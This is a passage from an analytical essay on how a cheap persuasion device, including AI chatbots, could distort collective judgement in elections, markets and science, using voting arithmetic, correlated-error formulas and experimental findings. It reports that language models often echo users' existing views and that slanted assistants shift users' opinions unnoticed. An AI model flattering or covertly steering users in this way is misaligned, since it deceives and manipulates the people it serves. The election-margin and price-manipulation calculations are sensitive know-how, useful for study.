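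If a shared influence lowers every voter's chance of being right from 0.51 to 0.49, these figures reverse. The majority in a group of 1,001 is now right about 26% of the time, and the majority in a group of 100,001 is almost certain to be wrong. This can happen even if voters still err independently. The competence assumption has failed because each voter is now more likely to be wrong than right, so adding voters makes a wrong result more likely.

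The example assumes that each voter starts out only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If an influence lowered each voter's chance of being right from 60% to 58%, a majority vote of 1,001 people would still be almost certain to be right. A weak influence therefore does serious damage only when the group's advantage is already small. A close vote may indicate that the advantage is small, because a large group whose members were each right 60% of the time would split about 60 to 40.

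In a model the encyclopedia mentions, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. Suppose voters who judge alone are right 51% of the time and the probability of copying is 0.02. A voter is then right with probability 0.98 × 0.51, or 0.4998, if the leader is wrong, and about 0.52 if the leader is right. In an electorate of 100 million, the majority would therefore almost always side with the leader, even though each voter ignores the leader 98% of the time. If voters were right 60% of the time on their own, a wrong leader would bring them below half only if the probability of copying exceeded one in six.

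Condorcet's theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. The encyclopedia notes that judgements of taste may not have one, and that in a presidential election it is unclear whether the question is who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. If a vote only records what people want, a persuader can't make the group mistaken in Condorcet's sense. The objection to persuasion would then have to be that people no longer want things for their own reasons, which is premise 2 of the argument and doesn't depend on this arithmetic.

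### Common bias and correlated errors

The push from 0.51 to 0.49 is a common bias, because it moves everyone's judgement in the same known direction. Errors can also be correlated without a common bias. Suppose voters who all read the same newspaper estimate what each of many proposed dams will cost, and the newspaper's figures are too high for some dams and too low for others. The readers' estimates may be unbiased over many dams, but on any particular dam they share part of the same mistake, and averaging even a million of them cannot remove it.

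The variance of the average shows how much this matters:

variance of the average = σ²[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ]

Here *n* is the number of people, σ² is the variance of one person's error, and σ is the typical size of an error. The correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. For simplicity, σ² is the same for every person and ρ is the same for every pair. The formula comes from adding the *n* variances to the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and dividing by *n*². As the group grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the second approaches ρ.

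With independent errors, the variance would be just σ²/*n*. Comparing the two gives the effective number of independent judges:

effective number = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With a million people and a correlation of ρ = 0.01 between their errors, the effective number of independent estimates is about 100. If one person's estimate of a dam's cost is typically wrong by $200 million, the average of a million estimates would typically be wrong by $200,000 if they were independent, but by about $20 million with ρ = 0.01. Asking another ten million people would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. A correlation this small arises when a shared influence accounts for 1% of the variance in each person's errors, which nobody would notice in themselves or their neighbours.

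A group's judgements can be both biased and correlated. If everyone shares a bias *b*, the expected squared error of the average is *b*² plus the variance above. Whether the imagined device is best described as a source of bias or of correlated errors depends on what one knows. Once somebody has paid for a campaign against the dam, the device biases people in a known direction. For someone who doesn't yet know who will pay, or for what, it is a source of correlated errors, because it will make people wrong together in a direction that this observer can't predict.

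Correlated errors affect votes as well as estimates. A secret ballot prevents one vote from influencing another, but according to the encyclopedia, voters still share evidence, concepts and hypotheses, so their mistakes are correlated. Theorists can restore independence by considering only cases in which the shared causes are the same, but in some of those cases the evidence is misleading and the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Condorcet's two assumptions, that voters judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong, are therefore almost never both justified.

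Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated" and prove a replacement theorem in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. As the encyclopedia states it, *p*, each voter's chance of being right, varies with the circumstances and must be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below by that amount. Suppose a persuader lowers *p* to 0.49 in 30% of votes, and it is 0.51 in the rest. A huge electorate would be right 70% of the time, and a group of 1,001 about 59%. If the persuader did this in more than half of all votes, the condition would fail and the smaller group would judge better.

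Newspapers, schools and parties gave people shared errors long before language models existed, so a new shared influence has less independence to remove. If the correlation between people's errors, ρ, is already 0.05, a large group is equivalent to about 20 independent judges, and a new influence that raises ρ to 0.06 reduces this to about 17, a real but limited loss. Existing correlation doesn't protect the group against bias, though, because an influence that pushes everyone the same way shifts the average judgement by the same amount whatever ρ was before.

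### Two experiments on seeing other people's answers

In the formulas, shared influence is only a source of error. But other people's opinions also contain information, so hearing them could improve a group's judgement. Two well-known experiments led to different conclusions about whether it does.

Lorenz and colleagues put 144 students at ETH Zürich into groups of 12, each student in a separate cubicle. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006 (198). They answered each question five times and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Between answers, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's previous estimates for another two, and nothing for the other two.

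When students could see others' estimates, their own converged sharply, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to lie nearer the edge of the group's range. Counting outward from the middle estimate, it took about one more estimate on each side to enclose the truth than in groups without feedback. Students nevertheless became more confident. Nobody was trying to persuade them, and they saw only numbers from people who had no reason to mislead anyone.

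The combined estimate here was the geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few enormous guesses. It was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in 77% of cases, while the ordinary average was closer in only 21%. So even independent estimates do not produce an accurate group estimate unless the method of combining them suits the way people err.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, used a larger sample and varied who could see whose answers. They placed 1,040 people in online networks of 40 and another 320 in control groups without feedback. In the decentralised networks, each person saw the average estimate of four others. In the centralised ones, one person was linked to all 39 others, who saw only that person's estimate. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the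 percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They answered three times and earned more for accuracy.

In the decentralised networks, the error of the average estimate fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first estimates, a modest improvement of about a ninth. The error fell in 12 of the 13 networks, while in the control groups it went only from 0.69 to 0.68. The estimates in the decentralised networks also became much more alike, with their spread falling from 0.96 to 0.55, so a group can converge without becoming less accurate. Becker and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to the way people revised their answers. Those who started further from the truth tended to change their answers more, which gave the more accurate participants greater weight in the final average.

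In the centralised networks, the result depended on the central person's estimate. When it was on the same side of the group's average as the true answer, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it was on the opposite side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. Choosing a good estimator for the central position would not have helped much, because accuracy on one question barely predicted accuracy on another, with average correlations of about 0.04 and 0.03 for the two kinds of question.

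The central person was an ordinary participant who was paid to be accurate and could see the others' average. A hired persuader decides in advance which way to push people and has no need to listen to them, which would presumably do more harm. But the other 39 participants saw only the central person's answers, so that person had much more influence over each of them than the imagined device would have.

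The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. If people disagree less while the group's error stays the same, the diversity prediction theorem implies that individuals became more accurate on average. In the crate example, if each person moves halfway towards the average of 105, the average is still wrong by 5 kilograms, but the individuals' average squared error falls from 375 to 112.5. Becker (2018), in a dissertation of the same title, makes this point about the Zürich experiment and cites a reanalysis of its data that found this improvement in individuals. He also argues that the experiment was too small to detect a gain in the group's accuracy.

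Other research also suggests that feedback can help. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites earlier work in which people became more accurate after receiving statistics or arguments from a previous round of answers. The outcome probably also depends on people's initial estimates, as *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* indicates in trying to reconcile the conflicting results. Centola's (2022) review of the field, *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, identifies centralisation as the key network property for the wisdom of crowds.

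These experiments used questions with checkable answers and paid people for accuracy, and most political arguments have neither feature. Still, the results suggest that a group benefits when many people influence one another and those who know less revise their answers more. The encyclopedia describes a similar benefit from discussion, which makes judgements more alike but also gives each person more sources to draw on. Influence from a single source is riskier, and its effect depends on whether the source is more reliable than the group. If everyone adopted the view of a source that is right 90% of the time, the 1,001 voters in the earlier example would gain, since their majority is right 74% of the time without it, but the 100,001 voters would lose, since their majority is almost never wrong.

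A device that argues for whoever pays is right only as often as its customers are. If they are right half the time, both groups would be worse off adopting its view. The accurate chatbot in the dam example is a better source, and it could improve a million voters' judgements while making them more correlated. People would have trouble telling these cases apart if the persuader disguised one source as many, for instance by running fake accounts that pose as separate citizens.

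### When millions consult the same few assistants

A group's errors can become correlated even when nobody is trying to mislead its members. If millions of people ask the same AI assistant about a proposed tax, and it overstates how much the tax would raise, their views will be wrong in the same direction. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues argue in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that even weak biases in widely used language models could significantly change the distribution of political beliefs. They infer this from the number of users and did not test it.

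AI assistants may be less politically biased in ordinary use than some tests suggest. Researchers have often measured bias by making models answer multiple-choice questionnaires, and some models then favoured libertarian and progressive answers. When models could answer freely, they usually gave balanced replies or declined to take sides. These findings concern models from 2024 and earlier, and models that give balanced answers about candidates could still share a factual mistake about a tax.

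Summerfield and colleagues report that models often express views the user already seems to hold, because the people who rated answers during training tended to reward agreement. This tendency works against uniformity, since an assistant that agrees with both a supporter and an opponent of the tax may make both more wrong, but in opposite directions. That could increase polarisation without giving the whole population a common bias.

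Experiments with deliberately slanted assistants show that users can adopt the slant. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 people, some of whom wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of an issue. Those who used the assistant were about twice as likely to write in agreement with that side as people who wrote without it, and a survey indicated that their opinions had shifted too. Most did not notice the bias. Naaman, one of the researchers, said co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". The team found a similar influence on a second topic but did not yet know how long it lasted.

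The assistant in that experiment was deliberately slanted, so the result shows how a bias passes to users, not how biased ordinary assistants are. "Twice as likely" describes what people wrote, and someone can accept a suggested sentence without believing it, so the number who held the opinion may not have doubled.

In the third experiment of *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, published in 2025, about 190 people chose character traits for men and women, first alone and then with recommendations from a simulated AI. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, supplied character descriptions to justify the recommendations. Choices became more stereotyped among participants whose recommendations reinforced gender stereotypes, and less so among those whose recommendations challenged them. A control group received neutral recommendations.

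The statistical effect was very large. Its partial η² was 0.60, which means that the difference in how the three groups changed accounted for 60% of the variation left after setting aside the other effects in the analysis. An effect this large is unlikely outside the laboratory, where people do not get a recommendation immediately before every judgement. The experiment also measured choices people made while they could see the advice, which is weaker evidence about what they believe afterwards. Like the person at the centre of Becker's networks, a shared adviser could improve or worsen everyone's judgement, depending on which way its advice leaned.

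Both experiments compared averages, so they are evidence that an assistant can introduce a common bias, but they do not give a value for ρ. To estimate ρ, researchers would have to ask users of the same assistant many questions with known answers, then check whether their errors were more correlated than those of people working without one. Similar wording in the users' essays would not be enough, because people can phrase things alike and still disagree, or express the same false belief in different words.

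A shared influence weakens a group's judgement less when its members are spread across more assistants. Suppose that an assistant accounts for 10% of the variance in each user's errors, that different assistants make unrelated mistakes, and that users' errors are otherwise independent. If everyone uses the same assistant, the average correlation between users' errors (ρ) is 0.10, and even a huge population is worth only about 10 independent judges. If three assistants have equal shares of the users, two people chosen at random have a one-in-three chance of sharing an assistant. The average correlation then falls to 0.033, and the population is worth about 30 independent judges. With a hundred equally popular assistants, it would be worth about 1,000.

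It is optimistic to assume that assistants make unrelated mistakes, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Three assistants may repeat the same popular error and so provide little more independent evidence than one. An assistant may still be worth consulting if it is right much more often than its users. But when it is wrong, users who compare answers will find that others agree with them, and this may make them more confident, as it did the students in Zürich.

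## Would markets and science correct the damage?

People who share a mistake need an outside check to correct it, such as an event that proves them wrong or someone who gains by exposing the error. Markets and science both have such checks, so someone could accept that the imagined device would bias many people's judgements and still expect traders and researchers to undo most of the harm.

### How a wrong price attracts its own correction

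Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how a society can organise its economy sensibly when nobody has all the relevant facts. He wrote that the knowledge exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" belonging to separate people. Prices bring these bits together. In his best-known example, a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them know what happened.

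A price will be wrong if the people trading at it are wrong in the same direction. Suppose a company's future profits make its shares worth $100 each, and a persuader falsely convinces some shareholders that its main factory has burned down. They sell, and the price falls to $90. Anyone who knows the factory is still standing can buy at $90 and expect to gain $10 a share when the company reports its usual profits. Their buying pushes the price back up. Economists loosely call this arbitrage, although strictly the word means buying and selling the same thing at different prices at the same time.

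Markets have an advantage over elections in correcting false claims, because a trader who sees through one can buy more shares, while a voter still has only one vote. A few well-informed traders with enough money could in principle cancel out the effect of a campaign that had fooled thousands. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, in *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders*, describe the traditional argument that misinformed traders buy high and sell low, lose money to better-informed ones, and eventually disappear from the market.

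### Why the correction may stop short

Finding out whether the factory is still standing costs money. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) showed that if prices always reflected everything anyone could find out, traders could not earn back the cost of finding it out. They would stop looking, and prices would stop reflecting that information. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices only partly reflect what informed traders know, which leaves enough error for those traders to earn back their costs.

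Suppose an investigation costs $1 million and a fund can buy $50 million of shares before its own buying raises the price. The fund gains only if the shares are more than 2% too cheap. A device that made many such shares 1% too cheap would create errors that nobody had a reason to correct. The threshold would be lower for a very large company, because a fund could buy many more of its shares without moving the price.

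Even a trader who knows the facts may hesitate to bet against a wrong price. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, modelled a market in which "noise traders" act on false beliefs that change unpredictably. Someone who buys an underpriced asset can't be sure that it won't become even cheaper before they need to sell. This risk makes rational traders bet less, so prices can stay far from their proper level even when the asset itself is safe. Noise traders may even earn more on average than rational investors, because they bear more of the risk they create, and in that case they won't disappear from the market.

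The imagined device could make this problem worse, because the errors of noise traders who had all seen the same campaign would no longer cancel out. Prices also become harder to predict if nobody knows what message the next customer will pay to spread, and this deters the traders who would otherwise correct mistaken prices.

Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, add that a trader can bet correctly and still run out of money before prices correct. In their example, two nearly identical contracts for German government bonds sell for 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts down a deposit of 6,500 marks. If the prices converge, the arbitrageur gains 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the arbitrageur must pay 5,000 marks immediately, and one without the cash has to close the trade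 at a loss.

Professional arbitrageurs mostly invest other people's money, and those investors may see only that the fund has lost money. In the paper's simplest formula, a return of *x* multiplies the money in a fund by *ax* + 1 − *a*, where *a* measures how strongly investors react to performance. A fund that loses 10% has *x* = 0.9. If *a* is 1, investors leave their money in and the fund keeps 90% of what it had. If *a* is 3, they withdraw some and the fund keeps only 70%. Arbitrageurs can therefore have the least money to invest when prices are most wrong and their trades promise the largest profits. This would help a persuader who could afford to keep a campaign going.

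Investors with little money of their own can get around some of these limits. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes how they identify overvalued companies, publish credible evidence, and profit if the share price falls. They rely on other shareholders to push the price down by selling, so this correction itself depends on persuasion. It would become less reliable if a device could make a false report about a sound company as convincing as a true one.

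### Attempts to distort prices on purpose

Economists have mainly used prediction markets, where people bet on events, to test how well markets recover. A share might pay $1 if a candidate wins and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents suggests a 60% chance of winning. Politicians have sometimes bet on themselves, hoping to look more popular.

In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in laboratory markets for an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders learned one amount it would not pay, and the other half learned another, so the traders could identify the right amount only by combining their information. In some markets, some traders had a financial incentive to push the price up. Prices in those markets were no less accurate than in the others. The other traders appeared to compensate for the manipulators' offers by changing the prices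 at which they were willing to trade.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, give a theoretical reason why manipulation might even help. When traders don't know which price a manipulator wants, the manipulator's trades create more opportunities for informed traders to profit, which gives people a stronger incentive to become informed. In the model, this can make the average price more accurate. The result depends on traders being able to afford the research and on the manipulator not having changed the traders' beliefs.

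Laboratory markets are usually small, and their traders are often students betting on abstract questions. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold, a website where users bet with a currency they could donate to charity but not withdraw. In each of 817 markets, they chose at random to bet until the price rose by five percentage points, bet until it fell by five, or do nothing. They avoided markets that would have cost more than the equivalent of $2 to move.

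The bets created an average gap of 10 points between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, by which time other traders had removed less than half of the distortion. The researchers had no information about any of the events and had placed only one bet in each market.

An earlier field experiment found almost the opposite. As Rasooly and Rozzi recount, the economist Colin Camerer bet on random horses at a racetrack and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to disappear within about 20 minutes. Regular racegoers probably agreed more closely on each horse's chances than Manifold's users did on wars and elections, so a false signal would have been easier to recognise.

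Manifold markets with at least the median number of traders removed 33% of the distortion in a week, compared with 17% for those with fewer traders. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, removed 47%, compared with 23% for other Manifold markets, though this difference was less certain statistically. An independent estimate probably helps because traders don't have to rely on the market price for information.

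In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders correct a false price less when they rely on it to form their own estimates. A trader who privately puts an event's chance at π and sees a price *p* adopts the estimate λ*p* + (1 − λ)π, where λ is the weight given to the price. With λ = 0.4, someone who believed 50% and sees 55% now believes 52%, and has less reason to bet against the false price. In simulations, a market of 11 traders who ignored the price removed about 40% of a five-point distortion. When traders relied on it completely, they removed none. Persuading traders directly could have a similar effect, since those who accept a false claim have no reason to correct the price. Rasooly and Rozzi tested only trades, but they suggest studying whether misleading comments would also distort prices.

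A follow-up in 110 markets that used currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results. The researchers moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices partly recovered, but those the researchers had pushed up remained higher on average throughout the week. These markets were still far smaller than a major stock exchange, where more people would have a reason to investigate. But undoing a distortion in a large market costs much more, so Rasooly and Rozzi suspect it might last longer there.

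Manipulation can do harm even when prices remain accurate. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) studied people acting as managers who could base decisions on market prices. The managers underused the information in the prices when manipulators were present. They also made worse decisions when they suspected manipulation, even when there was none. The imagined device could therefore make markets less useful just because people knew it existed.

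### When the persuader changes what people want

Election bets are settled when the votes are counted, and investors eventually learn whether a company makes a profit. Most of what people buy has no later result that shows whether the buyer was right. If a campaign persuades 2% of households to want a more expensive car, the price rises and accurately reflects the new demand, and nobody can make money by betting that the buyers are wrong about what they want.

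An investor who sees through the campaign and bets against the manufacturer may lose money, because the extra sales are real and justify a higher share price. If such campaigns work reliably, financial markets will direct more money to the companies that run them.

Consumers discover some mistakes after they buy. A driver who expected a comfortable car and got an uncomfortable one can complain, return it or warn others. This check is much weaker for a supplement that promises to prevent an illness thirty years from now, because buyers who stay healthy can't tell whether it helped. If a persuasion campaign has changed people's tastes, they may be satisfied with what they bought. Whether they still have grounds for complaint depends on what makes a preference one's own, and markets can't settle that question.

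### How researchers settle on an answer

Science has no market prices, but researchers can correct a mistake by running another test. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published a model in 1998 that shows how this can work and how it can fail, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied it to science. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a version in which researchers choose between two options. Suppose they are doctors and the options are treatments. Treatment A is well understood and succeeds half the time. Treatment B is new. It succeeds 55% of the time, but the doctors know only that the rate is either 55% or 45%.

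Each doctor starts with a credence, a probability between 0 and 1 that B is better. Those with a credence above 0.5 try B on some patients, and the rest use A. They then share their results with the colleagues they are connected to and update their credences by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Each success with B multiplies the odds that B is better by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. A doctor's credence of 0.50 would rise to 0.69 if B succeeded in seven patients out of ten, and fall to 0.40 if it succeeded in four.

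Repeated tests usually lead the whole group to the better treatment. But if every doctor's credence that B is better falls below 0.5, perhaps after an unlucky run of results, they all go back to A. Nobody then collects more evidence about B, so the mistake becomes permanent. Zollman found that a group can do better when each researcher hears from fewer colleagues, because an unlucky result is less likely to stop everyone from testing B. According to later work, this advantage appears only when the better option is hard to identify.

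A persuader could exploit the same weakness. Lowering credences by 0.02 would not change the choices of doctors at 0.90, but it could stop the last few doctors at 0.51 from trying B. A weak influence could therefore have a lasting effect if it came when support for the better treatment had almost disappeared.

### Misleading people with true findings

A persuader may not need to influence researchers. Weatherall and colleagues added policymakers to the model, who see some of the results but run no tests, and a propagandist, who sees all of them. The propagandist sends every policymaker only the results that make B look worse. They based this strategy on the American tobacco industry's response to evidence that smoking causes cancer. In 1954, an industry research committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

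A propagandist can find plenty of material in honest research. If B succeeds 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-patient studies will show fewer than five successes. Among 200 such studies, about 52 will therefore make B look worse than A, even though nobody has made an error or lied. B's success rate in those 52 averages about 35%. A policymaker who saw only them would have real results from 520 patients and would draw the wrong conclusion.

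Hearing directly from the doctors helps, but policymakers may need to hear from most of them. An average study of B has one more success than failures, while an average misleading study has about three more failures than successes. The 52 misleading studies therefore offset about 158 average ones, so a policymaker who also received the propagandist's selection would typically have to follow about 79% of the 200 doctors to reach the right conclusion. Someone who recognised repeats and counted each study once would need to follow about 44%.

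Weatherall and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The simulated researchers often settled on the better option while the policymakers became nearly certain that the worse one was better. Policymakers who listened to more researchers were harder to mislead. But adding researchers didn't necessarily help, because if policymakers could still listen to only a few, the extra studies mainly gave the propagandist more to choose from.

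Larger studies make selective publication much harder. If doctors divide the same 2,000 patients among 20 studies of 100 each, only two or three studies will typically show fewer successes than failures. If they run two studies of 1,000 instead, almost certainly neither will. For the same reason, a propagandist who pays for research gains most by splitting it into the smallest studies possible. With 1,000 patients, the propagandist could in theory run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only the 450 or so failures.

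Funding can also bias the evidence even when no results are hidden. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner describe how an industry can identify researchers whose methods tend to produce favourable findings and fund more of their work. In one case, companies funded studies of whether certain heart drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, and the drugs seemed very successful. Later studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs made death substantially more likely. The funded researchers could have been entirely sincere.

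The simulated policymakers are more trusting than real ones because they don't account for why the propagandist chose a particular study. The model therefore shows that selective sharing can work, but not how often it does. The tobacco campaign's influence is also hard to separate from that of the industry's political donations and the popularity of smoking. Weatherall and colleagues use historical evidence as well as the model to argue that the campaign delayed regulation.

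The imagined device would make selective sharing cheaper, and so would language models. An industry once had to pay staff to search hundreds of papers for the useful ones and explain them to officials. A chatbot could summarise the 52 studies accurately for each official and still mislead by omission, like the chatbot that never mentioned the villages below the dam.

### Replication and expert scepticism

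Repeating small studies doesn't prevent this kind of deception. If researchers repeated each of the 52 misleading studies with another ten patients, about 38 of the repeats would show five or more successes. The other 14 would appear to confirm the original results, and the propagandist could promote those results as replicated findings.

Combining every study works much better. Across all 2,000 patients, the success rate would be about 55%, with a standard error of about 1.1 points, which leaves little doubt that B is better than A. But researchers can combine only the results they know about, and they often leave negative or inconclusive ones unpublished. Weatherall and colleagues recommend giving scientists more credit for large studies, even those that find no effect, and having groups combine their small studies before publishing.

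Experts can also compare sources. A source whose studies of B average 35% success looks suspicious if everyone else's average 55%. Holman and Bruner found that researchers in their model could sometimes detect a biased colleague this way, particularly when studies were large. However, in other simulations by O'Connor and Weatherall, apparently sensible ways of discounting unreliable evidence could leave a community permanently divided.

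These defences depend on experts having enough time to examine the data. If language models make papers much quicker to write but not much quicker to check, reviewers will have less time for each one. Small and poorly designed studies could then accumulate, giving propagandists more to select from even if most researchers were honest. Language models could also help reviewers find missing results and repeated data, so the outcome depends on whether writing or checking speeds up more.

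### How quickly each institution finds its mistakes

A horse race settles every bet within minutes, so anyone who spots false odds can soon profit. Traders on Manifold sometimes had to wait more than a year for an answer, and many may have had little reason to tie up their money for that long. Share prices have no final settlement date, although company reports provide some of the same feedback. In all three markets, someone can make money by correcting a mistake before others notice it.

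Researchers usually have to wait longer. They must find funding, recruit patients and publish, and their reward for exposing an error is mostly reputation. The correction must then reach people outside the field, and even fair-minded reporting can slow this down. When Weatherall and colleagues simulated a journalist who always presented one study on each side, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when they saw all the evidence. Researchers had shown by 1953 that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, but many of the documents describing the tobacco industry's campaign became public through lawsuits only in the 1990s.

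Elections provide regular feedback, but it is hard to interpret. The count shows who won but not whether the voters judged well, and a government's results depend on much besides the voters' choice. Voters can remove a government they regret electing, usually after several years, but whoever persuaded them the first time can pay for another campaign before they vote again.

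## Could a weak persuader decide elections?

A persuader who wants to win an election has to change enough votes by polling day, and a later correction doesn't undo the result. The number of votes needed depends on the margin. In a race of 10 million votes split 51 to 49, the leader is 200,000 ahead. Each voter who switches from the leader to the opponent narrows the gap by two votes, so 100,000 switches produce a tie and one more reverses the result. A campaign for the trailing candidate would produce that tie if it reached half of the voters and achieved 2% net switching, which is the share of people reached who move to its side minus the share who move away.

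In general, a campaign narrows the gap by twice its reach multiplied by its net switching rate. The table gives the rate it needs for a tie.

| Result without the campaign | Reaches 10% of voters | Reaches 50% | Reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1 to 49.9 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 51 to 49 | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 55 to 45 | 50% | 10% | 5% |

If the imagined device switched a net 2% of the voters it reached, it could overturn any lead of less than two points by reaching half the electorate and any lead of less than four points by reaching everyone, but it could not overturn a ten-point lead.

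The 2% is a share of everyone reached, including people who already supported the campaign's candidate. If the campaign picks people at random, only 51% of them are opponents, so about 3.9% of those opponents must switch. A supporter who votes instead of staying at home changes the gap by only one vote, so a campaign that relied on turnout alone would need 200,000 such people.

Elections by district can make the persuader's task much easier. Suppose the same 10 million votes decide 100 seats, and one party wins 52 of them, including three by only 500 votes each. Then 753 voters switching sides, 251 in each of those three seats, would give the other party a majority. But the campaign would have to know in advance which seats would be that close.

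If the leader also runs a campaign that reaches as many people and persuades 1.5% of them, the two campaigns together move a net 25,000 votes to the trailing candidate, and the leader still wins by 50.75% to 49.25%.

Real campaigns must spend their money before they know the margin. If a candidate expects to lose by two points, and the forecast error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of three points, the chance of winning is about 25%. Using the device unopposed on half the voters raises that to 50%, and using it against the 1.5% rival raises it to about 31%. Many campaigns would pay a great deal for either improvement.

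### When opposed campaigns cancel out

The common reply to worries about campaign technology, that both sides will have it, holds only if both sides gain about the same number of votes from it. If two campaigns each reach half the voters and each would win over 2% of them, their gains cancel out. A campaign could make up for smaller reach with a larger effect on the voters it does reach, but in practice equal gains require similar access to the technology, similar skill in using it and similar reach. Both sides also need these in time for the same election, because copying a rival's methods two years later doesn't reverse an earlier loss.

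Opposing campaigns may differ a lot in persuasive skill. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. So a campaign using even very good human persuaders would not cancel out one that used AI to reach the same number of people.

A party that is honest about using chatbots to persuade could also be at a disadvantage. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment covering 60 policy issues in which conversations with a chatbot moved attitudes by about 13 points. A notice that the chatbot was an AI made almost no difference. When the notice also disclosed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and practices, the shift fell to 6.3 points. If that held in a campaign, a party that disclosed its purpose would have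 to reach about twice as many people to have the same effect as a rival that didn't.

Some contests have only one organised side. Suppose a proposed rule would bring an industry $50 million a year and cost each of 10 million households $6. The industry could reach every household for $500,000, or five cents each. The households would lose $60 million in total, but none would pay for a counter-campaign to save $6. Unless a party, newspaper or consumer group argues on their behalf, the industry's campaign will have no opponent.

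Primaries and local races involve fewer votes and usually less scrutiny. In a primary with 40,000 votes and a two-point margin, the winner changes if 401 voters switch from the leader to the runner-up, and reaching every voter at five cents each costs $2,000. The candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't use party labels to choose between them. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), some voters said they relied on chatbots for lower-level races, which get less news coverage.

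Equal campaigns might also affect the electorate without changing the winner. The economic model in *AI and Social Media* implies that competition between parties can encourage online platforms to earn money from targeted advertising instead of subscriptions. In that model, targeted advertising makes voters more polarised, which leads the parties to polarise too.

### Rich and poor campaigns

Whether cheap persuasion helps campaigns with little money depends on how cheap it becomes. Suppose one campaign has $10 million to spend on persuading 10 million voters, its rival has $1 million, and each wins over 2% of the people it reaches. At $5 a person, the rich campaign reaches 2 million people and the poor one reaches 200,000, so the rich campaign gains a net 36,000 votes. At $1 a person, the rich campaign reaches everyone and the poor one reaches 1 million people, so the net gain rises to 180,000.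 At ten cents a person, both campaigns can reach everyone, and the rich campaign no longer gains votes on balance.

Falling prices therefore increase the richer campaign's advantage at first and reduce it later. That advantage would probably not disappear, because the campaign could spend its remaining money on better data or on contacting people again.

Some evidence suggests that weaker candidates have been quick to adopt the technology. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected text and images from the websites, emails and X accounts of 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025, and used detection tools to estimate how much of it was AI-generated. After adjusting for other factors, incumbents' campaigns used about 20% less AI-generated content than challengers' campaigns. Money made little difference, as campaigns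 with about $238,000 used about 4% more than those with about $20,000.

These differences are relative to a small base. The tools flagged fewer than a tenth of the items, and such tools make mistakes. The study measured what campaigns produced, not whether it persuaded anyone. Use was about 16% higher among federal candidates than among candidates for state legislatures, so it was not heaviest in the smaller races, where a rival may be least likely to reply.

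Getting voters to talk with an AI system is harder than sending them messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, used an AI system to text voters. The system sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with it. At that rate, texting all 10 million voters in the earlier example would produce 170,000 conversations. If a net 2% of those voters switched, the candidate would gain 3,400 votes, which would matter only in a nearly tied race.

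Marty Santalucia, whose firm runs similar systems for Democratic campaigns, told CBS News that the detailed local knowledge they provide has "a very democratizing power". He has a commercial reason to say so. His firm reports over 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts, which implies a response rate of only about 1.2%. But he also said that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, which few door-to-door volunteers could expect.

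### The companies that supply the models

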